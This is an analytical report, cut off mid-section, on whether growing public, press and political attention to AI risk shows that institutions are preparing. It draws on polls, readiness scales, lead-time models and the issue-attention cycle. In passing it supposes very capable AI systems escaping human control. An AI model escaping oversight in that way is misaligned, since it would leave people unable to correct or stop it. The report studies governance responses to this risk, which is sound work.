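# Does Rising Attention to AI Risk Show That Society Is Preparing for It?

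## What attention and readiness mean, and how each is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) carries risks that range from fraud and lost jobs to the possibility that very capable systems escape human control. Public and political attention to these risks has grown a great deal since the early 2010s, but it is hard to tell whether that growth shows that society is preparing for them.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 US adults polled by the AP-NORC Center in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly. At the time, the country had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, describes a federal shift toward deregulation even as state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. This evidence could be read as showing a society that is becoming alert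 to AI risk or one that worries and does little.

Attention to AI risk has had three main peaks so far. The first came in 2014 and 2015, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk brought the subject into the general press. That peak was low by later standards. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI, but *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) shows that AI risk took up only a small share of *Wall Street Journal* articles before 2016. The second peak, in 2023, was much higher and came a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Two open statements marked it. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of large language models.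 Both researchers and company heads signed it (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In October 2025, between the second and third peaks, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public backs it. By the third peak, in September 2026, even leaders of the companies building the most capable models were asking for a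 slowdown so that regulation could catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

### Attention, concern and salience

Much confusion about public opinion on AI comes from mixing up attention, concern and salience. *Attention* is how much the public, the press and politicians notice and discuss an issue in a given period. *Concern* is the share of people who say, when asked, that an issue worries them. *Salience* is how much an issue weighs against other issues when people vote or lawmakers set priorities. For example, someone may be worried about AI but read nothing about it for a month and vote based on grocery prices.

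Researchers usually measure attention by counting news articles. They pick keywords, count the matching articles each month, and look for months well above the trend, as *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) does for nine public issues. These counts can overstate or understate attention. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for "AI" and its longer forms, and found 318 articles. They read them all and found that only 74 were really about AI, while the rest, more than three quarters, mentioned it only in passing.

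Article counts can also miss much of the coverage. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) began with 921,057 links to articles from six countries. Removing sites that only collect news or reprint press releases left 178,172, and they could retrieve the text of 31,252. The rest were no longer available or were behind paywalls, so the sample favors articles that are free to read. Allaham and colleagues also distinguish the intensity of coverage from its resonance, which is how relevant the public finds the issue. Even with cleaner data, an article count measures only intensity.

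Search data measures what the public does more directly. Google Trends scores each month's searches on a relative scale, with 100 for the busiest month in the period. The scores make peaks easy to spot, but they don't show how many people searched, and a new record month lowers every earlier peak. They also don't show why people searched, which could be out of fear or for homework.

Researchers measure politicians' attention to AI by counting how often it is mentioned in legislatures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* reports 1,889 mentions in the proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before and more than nine times the figure for 2016. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzes about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and finds that AI's share of them grew quickly but remained small, rising from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026.

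Counting mentions also doesn't measure what the speakers wanted. In the speeches about AI and work, 55.2% of the political responses that Chueri and Törnberg coded were about enabling AI and investing in it, while 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it. A rising count could therefore come from parliaments growing keener on AI. Counting witnesses at congressional hearings has a similar problem. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of AI-related witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, and industry became the largest group, with 37%.

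Closed poll questions measure concern. The pollster names the topic and offers a fixed set of answers, so the result depends heavily on the exact question. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, in the same month that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Both numbers can be right because the questions differ. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), who reviewed many such surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, warn that changing the terminology, or the time horizon from a lifetime to five years, can shift the answers a good deal. They also knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States as of April 2025, which makes it difficult to tell a real rise in concern from a change of question.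 And because the pollster brings up the subject, a respondent who has never thought about AI can still be counted as worried about it.

An open "most important problem" question avoids that last difficulty. The pollster mentions no topic and respondents answer in their own words, so an issue appears only if someone thinks of it unprompted. Other versions have people choose or rank issues from a list. These questions measure salience, and AI does far less well on them. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) ranks inflation first in early October, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which living costs came well ahead of AI.

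However, a ranking based on a question that allows only one answer doesn't record the issue a respondent would have named second. People can also be well protected from a risk that has low salience. Hardly anyone votes on aircraft maintenance, but governments regulate it closely.

### Readiness, and a scale for it

Readiness means the ability of institutions to prevent, detect or limit serious harm. There is no agreed way to grade it for AI. The six-step scale below was made for this report, and governments and scholars have not adopted it.

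| Step | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talk | Speeches, hearings, open letters | AI witnesses before Congress |
| 2. Voluntary commitment | A promise that its maker can drop without legal penalty | A developer's signature under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| 3. Proposed law | A bill before a legislature | The AI bills pending in Congress |
| 4. Binding law | A legal duty in force | California's SB 53, which makes large developers disclose safety protocols and incidents |
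| 5. Staffed capacity | People with the skill, money and access to do the work | The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States launched in November 2023 |
| 6. Capacity shown to work | A safeguard that has stopped a real threat or passed a realistic test | An inspector who finds a fault that testers planted in a model |

Neighbouring steps can be far apart. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, the web summary of the 2025 index, notes that proposed federal AI bills had multiplied while the number passed "remains low". The steps can also come in a different order. Britain set up its institute without first passing a general AI law. Reaching a high step shows readiness only for the danger it addresses. A well-enforced ban on faked intimate images does nothing about a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

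The scale draws on a distinction in policy studies between outputs and outcomes. Outputs are what a government produces, such as laws, agencies, budgets and published strategies. Outcomes are the effects that follow, which for safety policy mostly means harm avoided. The political scientist David Easton compared an output to a stone thrown into a pond and its outcomes to the ripples. Steps 2 to 5 are all outputs, and only step 6 requires evidence of how a safeguard performs under pressure.

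Most published measures of AI readiness track outputs because researchers can look them up. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades "readiness to manage AI risks" partly by whether a country has AI-specific laws, obligations for general-purpose models, a national strategy and a code of ethics, using data from legislative websites, government gazettes and similar public records. A country with good laws and no inspectors could do well on that part of the index. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports policy frameworks and their implementation separately. It also counts government-led initiatives, which are still outputs, and finds that 64% of the countries covered had at least one on AI literacy but only 24% had one on redress for people whom AI has harmed. Stanford HAI says readers should take its own count of national strategies "as policy intent rather than actual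 progress".

Companies show the same gap between naming a risk and dealing with it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. To count as substantive, a disclosure had to describe a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that AI is a fast-moving technology that might affect the business did not qualify, but a £5 million budget to bring three systems identified as risky into line with European law by a set date would have. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met this standard. The figure is approximate because the grading was automated and a single annotator supplied the human labels used to validate it. It also measures only what companies disclose, and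 a firm may have better controls than it describes.

Outcomes would be the better test if anyone could observe them. Thousands of road crashes happen every year, so researchers can compare deaths before and after a government changes the law. They can't make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the count is zero before and after the safeguard, whether the safeguard is excellent, useless or not yet needed. Jaworski and Sutton had a smaller version of this problem. Only seven reports in their whole collection disclosed a harm that AI had already caused, perhaps because the companies' controls worked, little had gone wrong yet, or firms kept quiet about what had.

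So evidence for step 6 has to come from substitutes, such as drills, planted faults, near misses, and the handling of smaller accidents of the same kind. These are much better evidence than a list of statutes, though a drill tests only the emergency its designers thought of.

### Three meanings of "indicates"

The claim that attention indicates preparation can mean at least three things:

- **Co-movement:** attention and preparation tend to rise together.
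- **Prediction:** attention rises first, and knowing about it improves a forecast of later preparation.
- **Causation:** attention brings about preparation that would not otherwise have happened, or not as soon.

If attention predicts readiness, it can help someone judge how ready a country is likely to be, even if it doesn't cause readiness. But someone deciding whether to spend years warning people about AI risk needs to know whether more attention would make a country readier.

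Suppose an AI company releases a model that can find security holes in banking software. Newspapers cover it the next day. The banking regulator's engineers read the company's technical report that same week, and over the following year the regulator hires a team to test banks' defences. Press coverage and hiring both increase because AI has become more capable, but the coverage doesn't cause the hiring. The regulator would have hired the same people without any press coverage.

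Attention predicts readiness in this example too, because journalists can write an article in days, while public bodies take months or years to build an institution. When attention and readiness share a cause, attention will often come first for this reason.

This matters for statistical evidence on the subject. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) applies a standard method, the Granger test, to American news and federal legislation. In its simplest form the test fits an equation like this:

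*yₜ = a + b·yₜ₋₁ + c·xₜ₋₁ + error*

Here *y* is the amount of legislation in a period and *x* is the volume of news. News "Granger-causes" legislation if past news improves the forecast beyond what past legislation already gives, so that *c* differs reliably from zero. The paper finds that it does. Despite the name, this is evidence that news predicts legislation, not that it causes it. News about the banking model would pass the same test, because the equation has no term for the model's capability.

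There is good reason to think that advances in AI capability drive coverage of AI. Bruinsma and colleagues summarise earlier research in which news about generative AI spiked at major technical breakthroughs and at policy debates. But policy may also drive coverage, since the press writes about a bill or a summit when a government announces it. If so, policy caused some of the coverage that appears to have led to it.

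Experiments can separate these possibilities, up to a point. The 2018 paper cites work by Gary King and colleagues, who artificially created short bursts of news among some readers. Such experiments can show that news moves public discussion. But researchers can't compare a Congress that saw a year of headlines about AI with an otherwise identical one that saw none. To study effects on laws and institutions, they have to compare dangers that drew a great deal of attention with similar ones that drew little, and examine records of who asked for a safeguard, when, and what they had ready to propose.

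## The case for debating AI risk before the most dangerous systems exist

People who warned early about AI risk argued that preparing for very capable AI would take years, and that a society that waited for a disaster before discussing the risk would have no time left to prepare. Most of them did not claim that attention alone would make anyone safer. But if they are right about the time needed, rising attention is a good sign even while few safeguards exist.

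### The Collingridge dilemma

The question of when to control a new technology is older than the debate about AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described it as a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018) quotes Collingridge: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

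Controlling a technology later is difficult partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups develop an interest in keeping a technology as it spreads. Anyone who then wants to restrict it has to overcome their opposition as well as solve the technical problem.

The dilemma alone is not a reason to act early, though writers on AI often cite it as one. If nobody knows enough early on to choose the right controls, acting early could mean choosing the wrong ones. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, move in small steps, and keep looking for mistakes after a technology had spread. He was wary of projects that take a long time to build, need a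 lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure, citing nuclear power and the US space shuttle as examples.

### The argument for starting early

The case for early debate about AI therefore needs more than Collingridge's dilemma. It can be laid out like this:

1. Safeguards take time to agree on, enact and build.
2. If they come too late, the harm may be impossible to undo.
3. Nobody knows when AI capable of such harm will arrive, and it may arrive with little warning.
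4. So debate has to begin before the danger is visible.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when to start worrying depends partly on when the problem will occur, but also on "how long it will take ...". If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing.

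Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable about the same mistake, and his publisher also released the fable separately as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014). A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl to help with the nests. One sparrow asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The elder bird answers that finding an owl will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look for one. The two or three who stay behind soon find that it's very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on.

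Bostrom had argued much earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), that nobody can use trial and error to manage dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He wanted more public awareness so that "constructive political debate about possible countermeasures becomes possible". He also thought democracies would struggle to act decisively without some public support, and that they could not wait for a visible demonstration of the danger "because it might itself be the end". The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told Scientific American that people made many mistakes with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, but that with human-level AI "we want to get things right the first time".

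Bostrom compared humanity developing AI to children playing with a bomb, and wrote that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur" (quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*). Experts who say a dangerous technology is not coming can be badly wrong. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) recall in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

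That document grew out of a conference in early 2015 and accompanied an open letter, which *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced on January 11. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". More than 8,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind. It asked for research and did not propose any law. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research grants on January 15, four days after the announcement. A donor can act that quickly because funding research doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Most of the safeguards that governments would need to provide take much longer.

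### The lead-time inequality

The argument can be written as an inequality. Society is ready in time if:

*time to agree + time to legislate + time to build capacity < time until arrival*

Suppose a country needs two years to agree on what to do, two to pass a law, and three to hire and train inspectors, for a lead time of seven years. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If everyone knew that dangerous AI would arrive in exactly 12 years, the country could safely do nothing for almost five.

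Now suppose the date is uncertain, with a 25% chance that dangerous AI arrives in 5 years, a 50% chance that it arrives in 12, and a 25% chance that it arrives in 25. The average is 13.5 years, so a government planning around the average might decide to wait 6.5 years before starting.

| Arrival | Chance | Start now (ready in year 7) | Wait 6.5 years (ready in year 13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 25% | Too late | Too late |
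| Year 12 | 50% | In time | Too late |
| Year 25 | 25% | In time | In time |

The country has a 75% chance of being ready if it starts now, but only a 25% chance if it plans around the average arrival date, even though that average was correct. Uncertainty about when dangerous systems will arrive is therefore a reason to start sooner, at least when being late is much worse than being early.

Even if the country starts preparing now, it won't be ready if dangerous AI arrives in year 5. To be ready by then, it has to shorten its lead time or delay the arrival. It could shorten the lead time by drafting a bill before there is a majority for it, or by hiring inspectors while the legislature is still debating. If that brought the total down to four years, the country would be ready in all three cases. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, prefers delay. Axios' *First look* (2026)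 reports its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

However, the inequality doesn't yet show that debate must begin before the danger is *visible*. If clear evidence of danger appeared ten years before the dangerous system did, a country with a seven-year lead time could wait for the evidence. The argument works only if the warning period is shorter than the lead time. Russell's asteroid is a slightly misleading example, because astronomers in his story know the date of impact decades ahead. With AI, the evidence might build up gradually through smaller accidents, or it might come very late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that after a sudden leap in capabilities it could be too late to reduce the risk at all. The most important disagreement between people who want to act now and people who want to wait for better evidence is probably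 about how much warning there will be.

Acting early also has costs. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compare early research to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even if a fire is unlikely. A rough version of that comparison says that acting early is worthwhile if:

*p × e × H > K*

*p* is how much an early start raises the chance of having the safeguard in time, *e* is the share of the harm that the safeguard would prevent, *H* is the expected harm without it, and *K* is the cost of starting early, including the cost of any bad rules. In the table, *p* is 50 percentage points. If *H* is 1,000 and the safeguard would prevent a tenth of the harm, an early start is worthwhile as long as *K* is no more than 50.

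The insurance comparison makes *e* easy to overlook. A homeowner can be fairly sure the insurer will pay after a fire, but nobody knows how well a safeguard designed today will work on an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### The objection that it was too early

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument that the debate was premature. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference that year.

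Ng thought that AI might turn evil in hundreds or even thousands of years, if ever, and said that this was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Someone who expected such AI much sooner could still agree with him that nobody yet knew what to do about it.

He supported his timetable by pointing out that machine translation systems had already processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He expected AI to take people's jobs and considered that the bigger worry, so he didn't think every AI risk was too distant to discuss.

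Russell replied that even a distant risk can call for immediate work if the solution takes long enough. He also thought the Mars comparison was unfair, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

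AI has advanced much faster since 2015 than Ng's timetable implied. Language models have made his translation example outdated, and nobody planning for AI risk can now assume they have centuries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes general-purpose AI as rapidly becoming more capable, with some frontier risks already causing documented harm.

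Ng's doubts that early work could be productive have held up better. A good part of the 2015 research agenda concerned formal proofs that software meets its specification, and it expressed the hope that building AI systems from separate modules would make such proofs easier. The leading models are instead large neural networks that nobody can yet verify in that way. Other parts of the agenda are still useful, such as its questions about cyberattacks, jobs, and how people could correct an AI system after building it wrong. But it is hard to learn to control something you don't yet have, as the sparrows in Bostrom's fable found when they tried to work out how to tame an owl without one. Researchers today can test a powerful model for dangerous behaviour instead of guessing what that behaviour might be like.

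Some safety researchers now combine Ng's caution with a much shorter timetable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that measures based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, so it puts off work on some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. But it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, and it relies on safety research speeding up along with AI progress.

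### The objection that early rules fit the wrong technology

An early debate can still produce bad laws, because legislators have to regulate a technology they can only imagine, and they may imagine the wrong one. In his 2002 paper, for example, Bostrom listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. The first was the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, such as the release of tiny self-replicating robots. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone shuts down. Bostrom offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion, but a parliament that had used it to set priorities would have regulated nanotechnology before AI.

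Acting early has sometimes led to mistakes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far. Early expert findings can also become the basis for a bad standard. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of the foremost expert on lead in the 1930s came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

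Critics say similar things about the European Union's AI Act. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) objects that the Act relies on risk categories fixed in advance, as if legislators already knew the risks. One participant in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, said that the Act took years to draft and that many people still saw it as rushed and too early. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that early interventions can set systems on a path that later regulation struggles to correct. This is Collingridge's problem again, except that part of what becomes hard to change is the law.

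One reply is that legislators can plan for their rules to be wrong. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends building revision and rollback into a policy from the start. Maas suggests organising regulation around what AI systems can do, which should stay useful for longer than rules about a particular design. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep regulation flexible, or researchers can try to predict early how different futures would unfold and which rules people would accept in them.

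Another option is to agree on a response now and apply it only if the evidence appears. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes risk management frameworks in which new evidence of a risk triggers specific measures. A legislature could decide, for example, that any model able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon must meet strict security requirements. The law would then be in place before such a model existed, without restricting earlier models. This works only if someone competent is testing the models and the legislature chose the right capability to test for.

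When a technology has no specific rules, courts still apply general criminal, contract and liability law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Robert Morris, whom the US government prosecuted for releasing an early internet worm. The report also argues that early design choices and security practices shape what governments can do later. It describes the most extreme warnings as uncertain, but says that if they are right, the consequences of doing nothing now are extremely severe.

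None of this settles which measure a government should choose, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about that. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), for example, calculates how long a delay would be worthwhile for people alive today, counting those who would die waiting for the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. In its simplest model, people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 40 is roughly 3% of 1,400.

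The model leaves out future generations, whose loss makes extinction much worse on many views. Bostrom leaves that question to later work, so the paper doesn't give his overall verdict on delay. When he adds safety progress over time to the model, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Such a short pause would depend heavily on preparation, because there would be little time to decide what to check.

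### Whether the warnings have moved governments

Some researchers think early debate about AI risk has already partly succeeded. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that expert warnings such as the two open statements of 2023 "triggered rapid political action". That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results with the federal government. In November, Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and both Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of these institutes.

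The speed is impressive and suggests that governments can do some things much faster than the seven years in the example above. The evidence that warnings caused the political response is weaker. Roussel and colleagues give a sequence of dates, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the warnings and the response. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Some of the progress was also easy to reverse, as President Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

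The paper's main contribution is a model of why warnings might matter. In the model, two rival states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winning state chose to race, there is a 15% chance that people lose control of the system, a disaster for both states. The states' choices depend on how bad each thinks that disaster would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

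For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, each state prefers to pause as long as its rival pauses too. A state prefers to pause while its rival keeps racing only if losing control is at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Between these thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

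Suppose years of warnings persuade both governments to raise their estimate from 1 to 5. They now want a joint pause instead of a race, which is a large change, but both may still race because neither trusts the other to stop. To pause together, they need some way to coordinate, such as an agreement that each can verify.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

The lead-time argument supports the claim that early debate is necessary, at least for safeguards that need broad consent. Legislatures are unlikely to pass costly laws, or governments to sign treaties, about a danger few people have discussed. Other safeguards need much less public debate. Musk's research grants didn't require any, and the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set limits on genetic engineering worked out their rules mostly among themselves.

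The case for debating AI risk early doesn't show that debate is enough. Debate can shorten the time a country takes to agree, but the country still has to pass the law and build the capacity, and it may never agree. Bostrom saw this in 2002, when he wrote that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union "was predicted but occurred nevertheless". Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Transformer in 2026 that the evidence "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He hoped for progress at that year's AI summit in India but did not expect treaties.

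The history of AI shows how much time can pass between a warning and a response. If a country with the invented seven-year lead time had started work when the open letter appeared in January 2015, it would have had trained inspectors by January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Britain and the United States launched their safety institutes only in November 2023, about a year after that release.

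## The case that attention fades, replaces action or makes matters worse

The lead-time argument holds only if a country that starts debating a danger early is still working on it years later, when it has to pass laws and hire inspectors. Sceptics doubt this for three reasons. The public may lose interest before anyone has built a safeguard. Governments may respond with gestures that calm people without changing what companies do. Or the attention may make good policy harder to achieve, and perhaps make the danger greater.

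### Attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest fades in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. Downs thought that what Americans saw as a crisis depended less on real conditions than on a regular pattern of excitement followed by boredom. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

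1. Pre-problem. The problem exists and may already alarm some experts, but the public has barely noticed it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events bring the problem to everyone's attention, and people are confident that society can solve it soon.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice, partly because the arrangements behind the problem benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars cause smog, for instance, but people keep buying them because they want to get around.
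4. Gradual decline. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually causing alarm.
5. Post-problem. The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

According to Downs, a problem goes through the cycle only if it hurts a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, much more than it hurts most people. AI fits this description for now, because fraud, faked images and lost jobs have hurt some people badly but haven't affected most. A catastrophe could affect everyone, but one that hasn't happened can't hold people's attention as well as everyday concerns like rent.

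These problems also come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI fits this description even better, because slowing it down would hurt the companies that build it, their investors, and everyone who finds the products useful.

Finally, Downs thought such problems were not exciting, or had stopped being exciting. Riots held the public's attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes fell when the coverage stopped. AI doesn't fit this description well, because companies keep releasing more capable models and any release can revive interest. Downs also thought that conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed a problem. The dangers of AI grow as the models improve, so if public attention does fade, it could do so while the risk is rising.

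Attention peaked three times in about twelve years, which looks more like repeated revival than a single rise and fall. AI's share of parliamentary speeches also kept growing after the second peak.

But when an issue needs dramatic events to revive it, preventing those events can let attention fade. Christopher Bellavita, executive editor of the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, applied Downs's stages to terrorism after the London bombings of July 2005. He thought that homeland security in the United States had been about to enter the post-problem stage, and would still do so unless terrorists attacked the country again. Interest in pandemics has also tended to fall between outbreaks. If the same holds for AI, a safeguard that prevents accidents will also make people less interested in paying for it.

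Fading attention doesn't have to mean failure, though. Downs pointed out that the institutions and programmes created when attention peaks almost always persist, and often do some good. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had set up for its War on Poverty and was still running when he wrote. Congress replaced it with another agency within three years of his writing, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, outlived it by decades.

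Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting the times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Peters and Hogwood found 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had at least one clear peak. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its changes in the 1970s.

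They also found support for Downs's claim that a problem gets more attention after its peak than before it. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. That figure needs some caution because one of the five areas was education, which was busiest in the last decade of their data and so has no later decade to compare. Housing, which was not among the five, peaked in the 1940s. It had 16 changes in the 1930s and about 16 per decade after its peak.

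Peters and Hogwood then compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Of the 12 areas they could compare, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven, in the following decade in four, and in an earlier decade in one. This is roughly what one would expect if governments respond to the public. However, grouping events by decade can hide which came first. An agency created in 1971 would be counted as simultaneous with public worry that began in 1979. If only new organisations are counted, the government's peak came before the public's in three areas. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that a reorganisation can leave policy unchanged, so their count measures government activity and can't establish that people were safer.

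Attention may fade more than concern does. Within about a decade of 1970, pollution had largely disappeared from the problems that Americans named unprompted, according to Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, but support for environmental protection stayed strong when pollsters asked about it directly. Resources' *Public opinion on the environment* describes environmental concern as universal by 1996, but only 12% of those surveyed in a Roper poll that year picked air and water pollution as one of their main worries.

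People may also stop worrying because a problem has got better. The Progressive Policy Institute gives this explanation for a later fall in the share of Americans who cared a great deal about polluted rivers, lakes and reservoirs, from 72% in 1989 to 46%. The Cannon Online makes the same argument about air pollution, citing an 82% fall in carbon monoxide levels and a 90% fall in lead levels between 1980 and 2010. Those improvements can't explain why pollution dropped off the list of top problems in the 1970s. They are a reason not to treat every loss of interest as neglect, though nobody can measure catastrophic risk from AI in the same way.

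Other scholars have described issues on which attention kept building. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013), a post on a course blog, contrasts Downs with the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone. They identified seven triggers that can turn private behaviour into a matter for government:

- social disapproval
- research that establishes the danger
- self-help movements
- demonising the users
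- demonising the industry
- action by interest groups
- a mass movement

The blogger thinks attention that builds up this way often leads to extensive government action, as it did for vaccines and tobacco. The blogger also wonders whether the mass movement might just be the start of Downs's cycle.

Tobacco's history supports both accounts. An early campaign persuaded fifteen American states to ban making cigarettes, or selling or giving them to adults. According to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, the campaign largely faded after the First World War, and by the late 1920s the last state had repealed its ban on sales. The second campaign lasted, and after the surgeon general's 1964 report linked smoking to cancer, Congress required warning labels in 1965 and restricted advertising in 1970.

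Even then, the strongest measures came from lawsuits rather than the elected branches. *Obesity, Courts, and the New Politics of Public Health* (Kersh and Morone, 2005) describes the public outrage after seven tobacco executives swore before a House subcommittee in 1994 that nicotine was not addictive. Congress still passed no significant law. The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco as a drug, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that it had no authority to do so. State attorneys general sued the companies, which led to payments of $246 billion and strict limits on marketing.

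The second campaign is good evidence that attention can last and lead to binding rules, but it's weaker evidence about the worst risks of AI. The settlement came 34 years after the surgeon general's report, and the lawsuits depended on millions of smokers who were already ill or dead. People injured by an AI product can sue in the same way, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

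### Attention replaces action

An issue can also lose urgency because the government appears to have dealt with it. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) that many public policies work mainly as symbols. When people are anxious about a threat they can't judge for themselves, they take a new law or agency as a sign that someone is protecting them, and they stop pressing for more. The organised groups that understand the details go on influencing how the agency works.

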